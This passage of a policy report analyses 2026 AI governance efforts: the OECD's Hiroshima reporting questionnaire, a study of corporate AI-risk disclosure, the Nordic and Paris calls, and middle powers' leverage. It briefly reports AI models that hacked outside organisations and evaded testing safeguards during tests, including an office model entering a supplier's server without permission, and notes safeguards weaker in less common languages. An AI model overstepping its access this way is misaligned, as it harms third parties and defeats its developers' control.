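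Anthropic filed its next report in the second quarter of 2026, although it had not pledged to report again. Amazon had not reported again by November. The new format should also make the answers more informative. Where Anthropic once named a web page, the OECD now gives it a list of practices to tick, and the ticks stay on record even if the company changes its pages. This is an improvement because Anthropic has already replaced the safety framework to which its 2025 report directs readers.

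A ticked box could show that Anthropic has a taxonomy of risks, but not what is in it, which risks worry the company most or what result would lead it to stop a release. Anthropic can explain these things in the free text or use that space for another link.

The OECD's register gives 2 October 2026 as the publication date for all 31 reports, so a report submitted in June was at least three months old before the public could read it. The delay hardly matters for a transport operator, but a frontier developer may have released a new model or changed its safety policy in the meantime.

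### The criticism that companies need not name their risks

*Unmitigated?*, published in October 2026 by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, makes the more basic criticism that a company can complete the new questionnaire without stating which risks it faces or which safeguards address each one. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the company is managing its most important risks, however many practices it describes.

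Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to answer customers and approve small refunds. The bank could truthfully tick that it has a taxonomy, tests its systems and trains its staff, without mentioning the obvious danger that fraudsters will talk the agent into paying them. If it had to name that risk and the safeguard against it, such as having a person approve any refund above €50, a reader could ask whether the limit is low enough. A reader would also easily notice if the bank left fraud out.

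The study draws on what large companies publish when nobody requires them to list their AI risks. The researchers took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They searched company websites, used an AI agent to find more documents and emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied. This gave them 539 documents, including an annual report from every company.

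A language model then marked passages in which a company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people reviewed every classification. Recognising a risk counted even if the company described no response to it. Even by this lenient standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight points. That implies roughly two-thirds of the companies outside the top 100 acknowledged none.

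Among the companies that did acknowledge risks, five risks, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, made up more than half of all acknowledgements. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities or competition that makes developers neglect safety, although a panel of 272 experts had placed both among the most severe risks for 2025 to 2030. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

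The study shows that companies often omit serious risks when they choose the topics themselves, as version 2.0 still lets them do. The OECD's reports may not have the same gaps, however, because the researchers gathered their documents before the OECD published any of the 31 reports, and their sample of listed companies leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which both discuss misalignment at length. A company may also manage a risk that it prefers not to discuss.

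The researchers suggest that companies report on a standard set of risks, plus others that fit their industry and their role in AI. The OECD could arrange this fairly easily, since the Hiroshima code already names seven kinds of risk and the questionnaire already distinguishes between roles. It could list the seven and ask each company to mark the ones it faces and name its main safeguard against each. Companies would probably resist mainly out of concern that such a list would help anyone who later sued them, which suggests that the answers would be useful.

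*Unmitigated?* also compares AI reporting with climate reporting, which began with inconsistent voluntary reports and later became compulsory in some countries. It cites research on British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to European competitors after the United Kingdom made them report their emissions. This is encouraging evidence for compulsory reporting but weaker evidence for a voluntary scheme like the OECD's. Emissions are also measured in tonnes, and AI risk has no similar unit, so even compulsory AI reports would be harder to use in this way.

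### Whether small firms dilute the code

The G7 wrote the Hiroshima code for organisations that develop "the most advanced" AI systems. Most of the organisations that reported in 2026, including a South Korean preparatory school, do not fit that description. The OECD deliberately widened the framework and wants more small and medium-sized firms to take part.

IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) quotes Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general. Masaki expects that letting many kinds of organisation show their attention to security and transparency will help AI spread to more industries and to both large and small firms. The OECD also hopes that more reports will spread good practices and build trust. These are reasonable aims for an economic organisation, but a framework could help AI spread while doing little to prevent the harms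 on the code's list.

A better argument for including deployers comes from the way agents work. The customer, not the model's developer, decides which mailboxes an agent can read and whether it can spend money, and eight of the 26 organisations with agents already assess risk at this level. If only developers reported, nobody would describe these decisions. The same applies to simpler systems. *Unmitigated?* gives the example of one vision model that a hospital uses to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer uses to process returned goods. The hospital has to worry about lower accuracy on darker skin and the retailer about fraud, and neither of them trained the model.

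Small firms do not necessarily write worse reports. In Bogen and colleagues' table of first-round reports, the report from MGOIT, a Romanian company with fewer than ten employees, is 22 pages long, more than twice the length of Anthropic's. MGOIT reported again in 2026. This proves little about the quality of its reports, but the company clearly did not need a simpler form to take part.

The risk of dilution comes mostly from the OECD's decision to simplify the form for everyone, which lets OpenAI tick the same boxes as a firm of eight people. The OECD could have written a short version for small firms and kept, or even toughened, the questions for frontier developers. Large developers can still explain more in the free text, but in their 2025 reports, some explained very little when they had the choice.

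A wider membership also makes the totals easier to misread. If 30 more small deployers report next year and all of them describe how they identify agents' risks, the share of organisations doing so will rise sharply, even if no frontier developer has changed anything. The OECD can prevent this misreading by publishing results separately for each role. It would do well to start in its next analysis, and to include a list of the leading developers that pledged to report but did not.

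## 2026: new pledges and calls led by India, the Nordic countries and France

While the OECD was simplifying its questionnaire, several governments sought new promises from developers. India announced a set of company commitments in February 2026. In September, Finland and Norway led a group of governments in calling for stronger control of frontier models, and in November France persuaded governments and companies to sign the same text.

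### India's company commitments

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. At the summit, its government announced voluntary commitments by Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and by large foreign developers. India also joined the US-led Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains there.

Companies commit to sharing anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. They also commit to doing more to test how well their models work in different languages and cultures, especially in the Global South.

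The Hiroshima code includes neither of these, so India seems to have used its position as host to add its own concerns. The usage data could be valuable to governments that have no other way to get it. A labour ministry in Nairobi, for example, can't easily find out which tasks Kenyan firms now give to AI, while the companies that run the models can. But each company decides how to group its data, and a single figure for all of Africa would not help the ministry much.

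Testing in more languages matters for safety as well as usefulness, because safeguards that work in English sometimes fail in less common languages. If a model refused 99 of 100 dangerous requests in English but only 80 of 100 in Swahili, translating a request into Swahili would make an answer twenty times as likely. A developer that tested in Swahili would discover this, but the commitment sets no minimum result and does not require the developer to fix the problem before release.

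More than 80 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a separate summit declaration that places no duties on companies. Neither country endorsed the more demanding calls that followed in September and November.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

By September 2026 governments had new reasons to worry about controlling AI. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during testing. Several technology leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had then called for slower development.

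Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their initiative at the United Nations in New York on 21 September. It does not ask for a slowdown. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
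2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

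In the first demand, "mandatory" means that companies should make testing compulsory in their own protocols. The call includes no demand for governments to require testing by law.

The first demand also fits the recent incidents poorly. The leaders cite AI models that got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems, but testing before deployment would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during the tests. Better containment might have prevented it, along with a rule requiring companies to assess a model before their own staff use it.

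The call's second demand goes further than the Hiroshima process. Many of the endorsing countries have nobody who could evaluate a frontier model, and they would gain more from access to another country's evaluators than from what a company publishes about itself. The call does not specify who would pay for this access or which evaluators would count as trusted.

### A possible institution under the United Nations

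Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites under agreements with the states concerned, and much of its work is accounting for physical material. An AI agency would have a harder job because there is no agreed way to measure most of AI's dangerous capabilities.

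An institution of the kind Støre described would presumably have convened states when OpenAI reported that its Astra model might meet the company's own "Critical" threshold. But another company could set its threshold higher and never report reaching it, so the institution would first need its own thresholds, which the call does not set. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the call neither creates an agency nor requires testing, and that governments would have to negotiate all of this later.

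Such an institution might build on two bodies that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Unlike the G7 and the Friends Group, the Dialogue gives every UN member state a seat. But its mandate excludes military AI, and it produces a summary by its co-chairs instead of a negotiated agreement. It could therefore let smaller states express their views without creating any duties for companies.

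On the day of the Nordic launch, the scientific panel published a brief on AI safety and loss of human control. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and the call, and encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to work with the panel.

### Who endorsed the Nordic call

The first list has 22 names. Finland appears twice, through its president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the list covers 20 countries:

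- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Elsewhere:** Australia and Canada

A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21. Either one more had joined overnight or the count included Finland twice. The list remained open to other leaders.

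Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Moldova and South Africa were not on the October 2025 list of the Friends Group, so the call reached some governments that Japan had not recruited. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country supported the call because AI risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore require international cooperation. This is a practical concern for a small country like Singapore, which uses foreign models heavily and cannot regulate how their developers train them.

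Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the first list. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing. Britain and France have worked on AI safety in other forums, and the French presidency later cited the Nordic call approvingly, so their absence does not necessarily mean they opposed the call.

The absence of the United States and China is more damaging, because almost all frontier developers are based there. An institution without them could publish standards but would have little access to the models it was supposed to verify. On 20 September senior US and Chinese officials had also pledged further talks with each other on AI safety, and their presidents were due to meet four days later. If the two governments reached an understanding, the 20 countries behind the Nordic call might learn of it only afterwards.

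Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the whole approach. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that politicians are losing control of the companies, not the technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while those companies carried on. In his view, the EU and the US government could act immediately by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

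This argument is strong against von der Leyen, because the Commission had gained the power to fine developers seven weeks before she endorsed the call. It applies much less to Kenya or Moldova, which have no comparable law and no market large enough to make a threat credible. The EU can also enforce its own rules while governments negotiate an institution.

### What the Paris Call asks for

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 people in Paris and by video. The meeting followed up on talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian in June, where governments had also argued over access to American models. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

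The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Nordic call among the efforts it builds on. It reports agreement on the need for "a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", for rigorous evaluation standards, and for quick results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives a detailed account of the commitments. Several of them go beyond the Hiroshima code:

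| Subject | Hiroshima code | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | Names only models that copy themselves or train others | One of the main subjects of evaluation, with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| **Test results** | Each developer publishes its own report | Signatories publish non-sensitive results in standard formats, in one public repository |
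| **Serious incidents** | Developers share information "as appropriate" | Signatories strengthen early warnings and consider a dedicated international mechanism |
| **Interrupting a model** | Nothing | Developers set up ways to stop their models |
| **Whistleblowers** | Developers make it possible to report faults to them | Governments plan secure, confidential channels for reporting systemic risks |
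| **Liability** | Nothing | Governments clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders |

Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, enable qualified outsiders to evaluate the models, and strengthen internal oversight. The Hiroshima code already covers most of this.

The repository may be the most useful new idea. Unlike the OECD's reports, it would contain test results, and a common format would let a bank in Oslo compare how two models did on the same test. The evaluations are meant to draw on the work of an existing international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI.

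However, the promise covers only "non-sensitive" results. Companies have good reason to withhold the exact steps by which a model helped design a pathogen, but they could also call a result sensitive because it was embarrassing. The repository would be much more informative if outside evaluators decided which results were sensitive, or if companies at least had to list every test they withheld.

### How a model could be interrupted

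A means of interruption is easy to picture when a model runs on its developer's own servers. The office model in the earlier example logged in to a supplier's server without permission. If all its copies depended on the developer's machines, the developer could halt them by no longer answering their requests. It would be harder to notice the intrusion in time and to have someone on duty with the authority to stop a product that thousands of customers were using.

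The promise means much less for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Mistral and the German company Black Forest Labs, which both signed the Paris Call, have released such models, and Hugging Face, another signatory, hosts such models for others. These companies could stop offering downloads or shut down their own services, but they could not recall copies that people already had.

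These measures are meant "to prevent cascading systemic risks", according to a passage of the call quoted in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Preventing such risks could require a company to stop a model before anyone fully understands what has gone wrong. A false alarm would cost the company money and disrupt its customers, so agreeing in advance on which signs justify a halt would help.

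### Whistleblowers and liability

Governments are responsible for keeping the promises on whistleblowers and liability. France, Finland and the Netherlands already have a whistleblower channel through the EU's AI Office, so the whistleblower commitment should make more difference in Canada, Norway and Bahrain. Even there it may help few people, because most employees of the leading American developers work in the United States, whose government did not sign. A Canadian official could receive a confidential report from an employee in San Francisco but could do little to protect that employee's job.

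On liability, the governments want to protect people who suffer harm and give companies legal certainty, but these aims can conflict. Legal certainty could come from making developers pay for any large-scale damage, which would suit victims, or from a low cap on damages, which would suit developers. The governments have promised only to clarify responsibilities, so they could still choose either.

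Still, the subject's inclusion is significant. At present, if an American model damaged a Norwegian supplier's server, the supplier might first have to find out which country's courts could hear the case.

### Who signed in Paris

Press accounts differ on who signed, mostly because they mix up attending and signing. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that the leaders of eight countries joined the French hosts: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, but the United States did not sign either.

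The number of companies varies for the same reason, since executives from seven companies attended but ten signed. The list from the Canadian prime minister's office, reproduced in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), includes six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri).

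| Home country | Companies that signed | Government signed |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI | No |
| **Canada** | Cohere | Yes |
| **France** | Mistral AI | Yes |
| **Germany** | Black Forest Labs | No |
| **Italy** | Domyn | No |
| **Japan** | Sakana AI | No |
| **United Kingdom** | Synthesia | No |

Only Cohere and Mistral are based in countries whose governments signed. The six governments can therefore use national law to hold very few of the companies to their promises, although France, Finland and the Netherlands can act through the EU.

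*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and China did not sign. Meta's absence was predictable, since it has also stayed out of the OECD's reporting and the EU code. Google has taken part in both, but because it did not sign the call, one of the leading developers has not promised to contribute results to the planned repository.

Every country that signed in Paris except France had endorsed the Nordic call, but 15 of the 20 countries that endorsed the call, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, did not sign in Paris. This may be only because most of their leaders were not at the meeting. Signing the Paris text also commits governments to more, and a state might want legal advice before promising to settle cross-border liability. The European Commission had endorsed the Nordic call, but dpa-AFX found no EU representative on the list of participants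 in Paris and asked whether Macron was bypassing the EU.

Japan's absence is the most awkward because the text is presented as building on the Hiroshima process. At the meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries can oversee models in different ways. This may be why Japan did not join, although the Paris commitments seem loose enough to allow several kinds of oversight.

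### The three initiatives side by side

The scheme from the opening section shows how much the three initiatives differ in form:

| | India's commitments, February | Nordic call, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who led the drafting** | India's government, as summit host | Finland's president and Norway's prime minister | The French presidency, as host |
| **Who endorses it** | Indian and foreign developers | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | 6 countries, 10 companies and 4 civil society organisations |
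| **What it asks** | Share information on usage; test in more languages | Test before deployment; share incident reports; explore a UN institution | Evaluate by common methods; publish results; give warnings; be able to stop a model |
| **Reporting and verification** | Companies report on themselves | Calls for independent evaluation and an institution that could verify | Promises outside evaluation and a public repository |
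| **What follows from a breach** | No penalty | No penalty, and no company has made a promise | No penalty announced |

The Nordic call has the broadest government support, but no company has backed it, so nobody can accuse OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI and nine other companies have made promises under the Paris Call, but far fewer governments support it. Nothing prevents the two groups of supporters from combining, and a country such as Kenya could sign the Paris text now. It would be supporting a finished document, as it did when it joined the Friends Group.

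Bahrain's position is slightly better. It has no frontier developer, but it signed in Paris at the start, alongside the companies whose models its citizens use. If the signatories now negotiate the evaluation framework and the incident mechanism among themselves, Bahrain could help write the details, where most of the practical decisions remain to be made. It is unclear whether it has the experts to do so.

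### The dispute over timetable and sanctions

Stanciuc reports that the French safety centre CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks teeth, and the text sets no shared limits on risk. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the Élysée's communiqué includes no timetable or system of sanctions. BetaKit also says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments and questions how effective they can be without the United States and China.

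The organisers argue that the risks are already real and that no state, company or international organisation can manage them alone. The French presidency also presents the call as the first declaration in which companies commit to supporting a coordinated international response. This somewhat overstates the call's novelty, because sixteen companies had already made international commitments in Seoul. But in Paris, governments and companies made promises to each other in a single document, rather than signing separate ones as they had in Seoul.

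Some executives have asked governments to take this role. At Evian, Altman told G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. OpenAI's signature in Paris is consistent with that request, though it requires little of the company until the promises have dates and details.

The lack of sanctions is easier to defend than the lack of a timetable. Six governments could not have agreed on fines for American companies during a video call, and trying to would have made the companies much less willing to sign. But a voluntary text can still include dates. The Seoul commitments had no penalties either, but they set a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, so outsiders could check which companies had met it. The Paris repository has no deadline, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is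 late. The signatories could fix this without reopening the text, for example by announcing a month by which each company will submit its first results.

### What has followed, and plans for 2027

The first steps after the Paris meeting were modest. On 12 November, Britain and Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which commits them only to explore possible areas of cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway could share what they know about testing and about the capabilities and risks of advanced models. The governments could also look for ways their initiatives might strengthen international cooperation on AI.

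The statement covers defence and computing infrastructure as well as safety. It creates no legal obligations and does not mention the Paris Call. It could still be useful to Norway, which has led a call for trusted evaluation and would gain closer ties to one of the most experienced government testers if the cooperation goes ahead. It also gives Britain, which was not on the first list of endorsers, a way to work with the sponsors of the Nordic call.

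Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Libnanews reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI at the forefront of the discussions, advance international standards and encourage uses such as research on cancer and dementia. Unlike the G7, the G20 includes China, India, Brazil and South Africa, so an agreement there would reach further than the Paris Call. It would also be harder to get, since the G20's digital ministers could not agree on a declaration in 2025.

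Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and the Paris signatories could make it the deadline for their first shared results.

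## 2026: the dispute over how much leverage middle powers have

The Nordic and Paris calls both assume that governments can influence frontier developers based in other countries, but this is disputed. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known appeal for governments to try.

### Carney's speech and the response

*Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026) argued that the world was going through "a rupture, not a transition", because great powers now use trade, finance and supply chains to coerce others. In Carney's view, a country that negotiates alone with a dominant power has to accept what it is offered, and competes with similar countries to be the most accommodating. He wanted middle powers to form a separate coalition for each issue with whichever states agreed on it.

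In the speech's only sentence on AI policy, Carney said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the companies with the largest data centres. The speech did not mention safety testing or codes of conduct.

Others soon applied the idea to AI safety. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) discussed what such a coalition could achieve within two years. It listed ideas from the sidelines of the Indian summit, including red lines for some AI capabilities, transparency guidelines and standard incident reports. President Stubb of Finland, who according to DW praised the speech, later helped launch the Nordic call.

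### The case for a coalition on safety

On 16 June, AI policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa under rules that let journalists report comments but not identify the speakers. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, speakers thought middle powers could create an influential authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China.

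Supporters of a coalition argue that each middle power is too weak to have much influence alone. Yoshua Bengio, who helped chair the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter, told The Logic that Canada was "too small by itself to have an influence" and should be forming partnerships. A coalition might also find allies inside the AI companies. One speaker in Ottawa, back from a trip to California, said that people working on frontier models doubted the US government's good faith and wanted middle powers to step in. This account is second-hand and from an unnamed source, but it is consistent with the executives' public requests for government oversight.

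Bengio also wants the coalition to build models. According to Aventine, a November 2025 paper that Bengio co-wrote argues that middle powers could feasibly produce frontier models together. A coalition with its own model would have an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers and know from experience what safety measures cost.

Middle powers are at a disadvantage in scale. The UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* puts Canada's national computing strategy at £1.1 billion, whereas five American companies expect to spend more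 than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone.

Some supporters of a coalition admit that it has little to bargain with yet. One adviser in Ottawa said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser saw this as the reason to build a coalition, but it also supports the argument for building up bargaining power first.

### The case for gaining bargaining power first

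Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four ways for a state to gain more control over the AI it uses, each with a different drawback.

| Approach | What the state does | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialise** | Becomes hard to replace in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | The technology moves on, or a foreign company buys the national champion |
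| **Align** | Commits to one superpower in return for access | The United Arab Emirates, first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre project | The superpower's priorities change |
| **Share** | Pools money, computing power and rules with other states | The EU | Members coordinate slowly and still depend on American cloud companies |
| **Hedge** | Combines suppliers from several countries with some capacity of its own | Japan | The mix is hard to manage and may make every supplier's government suspicious |

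Britain illustrates the risk of specialising. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss and recommends that governments be able to block such takeovers.

Brookings argues for a joint effort by Europe, Japan and South Korea to keep enough capacity and choice that dependence does not become subordination, without trying to match the United States or China. It sees the best opportunity in AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

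The effort would start with Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories and has investment from 44 companies and organisations. Its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which the US government could still restrict, and its schedule runs to about 2030. Brookings estimates that the whole effort would cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds can supply only tens of billions.

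This position rightly starts from what states can offer or withhold, but most of its benefits concern access and independence. A Japanese hospital that can switch suppliers is safer if an American model becomes unavailable, but switching does not change how OpenAI tests its next model. A government would still have to use its stronger bargaining position to ask for safety terms, and it might prefer to ask for cheaper chips instead.

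### The case for brokerage

Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that middle powers can gain an advantage by acting as intermediaries between the United States and China. Even developers cannot fully explain how their models reach an answer, and both governments have reasons to keep details secret, so the two countries struggle to check each other's claims about AI. Governance therefore has to rely more on audits, certificates and disclosure. A technically capable state that both sides trust can supply these or help make different systems of rules compatible.

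Tran studies three middle powers. South Korea delays commitments and keeps ties to both the United States and China. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, South Korea won waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix send American equipment to their Chinese factories without a licence for each shipment. Singapore cooperates with different partners on different subjects and links international standards with Southeast Asian rules. India reframes the debate. At the 2023 G20 summit, for example, it moved attention from precaution and security towards development and inclusion.

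South Korea's case is the clearest evidence of leverage, because Washington changed how it applied a rule. However, the concession protected two companies' business and had nothing to do with model safety, and the Trump administration signalled in mid-2025 that it might withdraw the waivers. India got companies to promise more language testing, but the promises were voluntary. None of the three cases shows a broker changing how an American or Chinese developer trains a frontier model, and Tran does not fully explain how these states gain influence.

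### The case for concentrating on deployment at home

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks advocates should stop trying to influence frontier development from abroad. Leicht considers the EU code's safety chapter a very effective tool for applying the AI Act, but doubts that the EU will enforce it once it becomes burdensome. A developer could then ask the US government for help. Leicht gives UN calls for red lines even less chance, because no US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy.

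Leicht also argues that foreign rules work best while few politicians are paying attention, because officials can agree on technical details, companies adapt, and the rules become hard to remove. AI is now too prominent to be regulated this way. Leicht adds that open attempts to constrain American companies from abroad have hurt the case for safety rules in the United States, where opponents can dismiss them as European imports.

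Leicht would rather have safety advocates help middle powers prepare for AI they cannot control. Governments could fund defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and plan for income to shift from their own workers to American AI laboratories, whose profits they may be unable to tax. Such preparation could also reduce the risk of conflict, because a country that feels threatened by AI might try to stop its development by force or by cutting off supplies.

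The great advantage of this plan is that countries can carry it out without anyone's permission. Norway, for example, can protect its banks against AI-assisted fraud. Leicht also disagrees with Brookings less than the headline suggests. Both want states to become stronger at home, and Leicht accepts that a stronger group of middle powers might one day affect AI development again.

The prediction about the EU remains untested. The Commission has demanded information from developers, which already goes further than Leicht seemed to expect, but it has not yet fined any of them. Leicht's plan also has a weakness, because defending a bank's software against AI-assisted attacks is easier with access to the best models, and in June 2026 that access turned out to depend on the US government.

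### The restriction of June 2026

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days.

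Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It called the flaw narrow and disagreed with the suspension, but complied.

G7 leaders met in Evian three days later. On the sidelines they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced American models, mainly with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The partners could be countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Japan Today reported that President Macron argued wider access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that could be shut off at any moment. Carney, who had warned in Davos against accommodating the powerful, reportedly agreed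 that the United States could lead a coalition on AI risks.

The leaders' published texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, although the OECD had relaunched its reporting framework less than three weeks earlier. The framework, a questionnaire about AI developers, was evidently not a priority while access to the models was in doubt.

The United States lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to the government's letter, as described by Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use. The government could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed.

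The restriction therefore ended through a bargain between Anthropic and its own government. Allied pressure at Evian may have helped, but the reasons given in the letter were the company's commitments and a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. The bargain also shows how quickly a government with direct power over a developer can obtain promises about future models, whereas the G7 had spent almost three years asking for similar cooperation in its voluntary code.

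Allies regained access but did not gain a right to it. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that partners should take part in designing such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that a European Commission spokesman welcomed talks on access but said EU legislation was not up for negotiation.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had regularly tested models before release, until US authorities had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

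The news came as Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as one of the "honest brokers" of AI and proposed a single set of global standards. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme" (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Britain has the technical skill that Tran considers essential to a broker, but it also needs access to the models it tests, and the US government can ask developers to withhold them.

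### Pax Silica

Many middle powers have responded to this dependence by moving closer to Washington. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Ten more members, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at a summit in late June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The order against Anthropic was still in force at the time.

In November the United States and nine of these partners went further with the San Francisco Declaration. The nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to work together against economic coercion and the theft or smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect infrastructure such as ports and energy networks, according to VOA (2026). The declaration does not cover how developers should test their models.

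Alignment did not protect Singapore from new restrictions. The State Department announced the declaration on 15 November. The next day the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries, exempting companies based in the United States (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). The rule was aimed at Chinese firms that use data centres in third countries, so it was not a punishment. But it is an example of the risk Chatham House sees in alignment, which is that the stronger partner's priorities come first.

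The United States may also want exclusivity. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, also discussed by Brookings, under which members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was an AI organisation that China launched in July with 29 founding members, but the wording is broad enough to cover a coalition of middle powers. It is unclear whether the United States sent the letter. Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation, and in September it also endorsed the Nordic call.

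### Whether the supply chain can serve as pressure

American developers depend on foreign suppliers. ASML's machines print the most advanced chips, and Tran cites a projection that South Korea would supply more than 60 percent of the world's memory chips in 2025. If the Netherlands and South Korea stopped deliveries together, building new data centres would soon become difficult.

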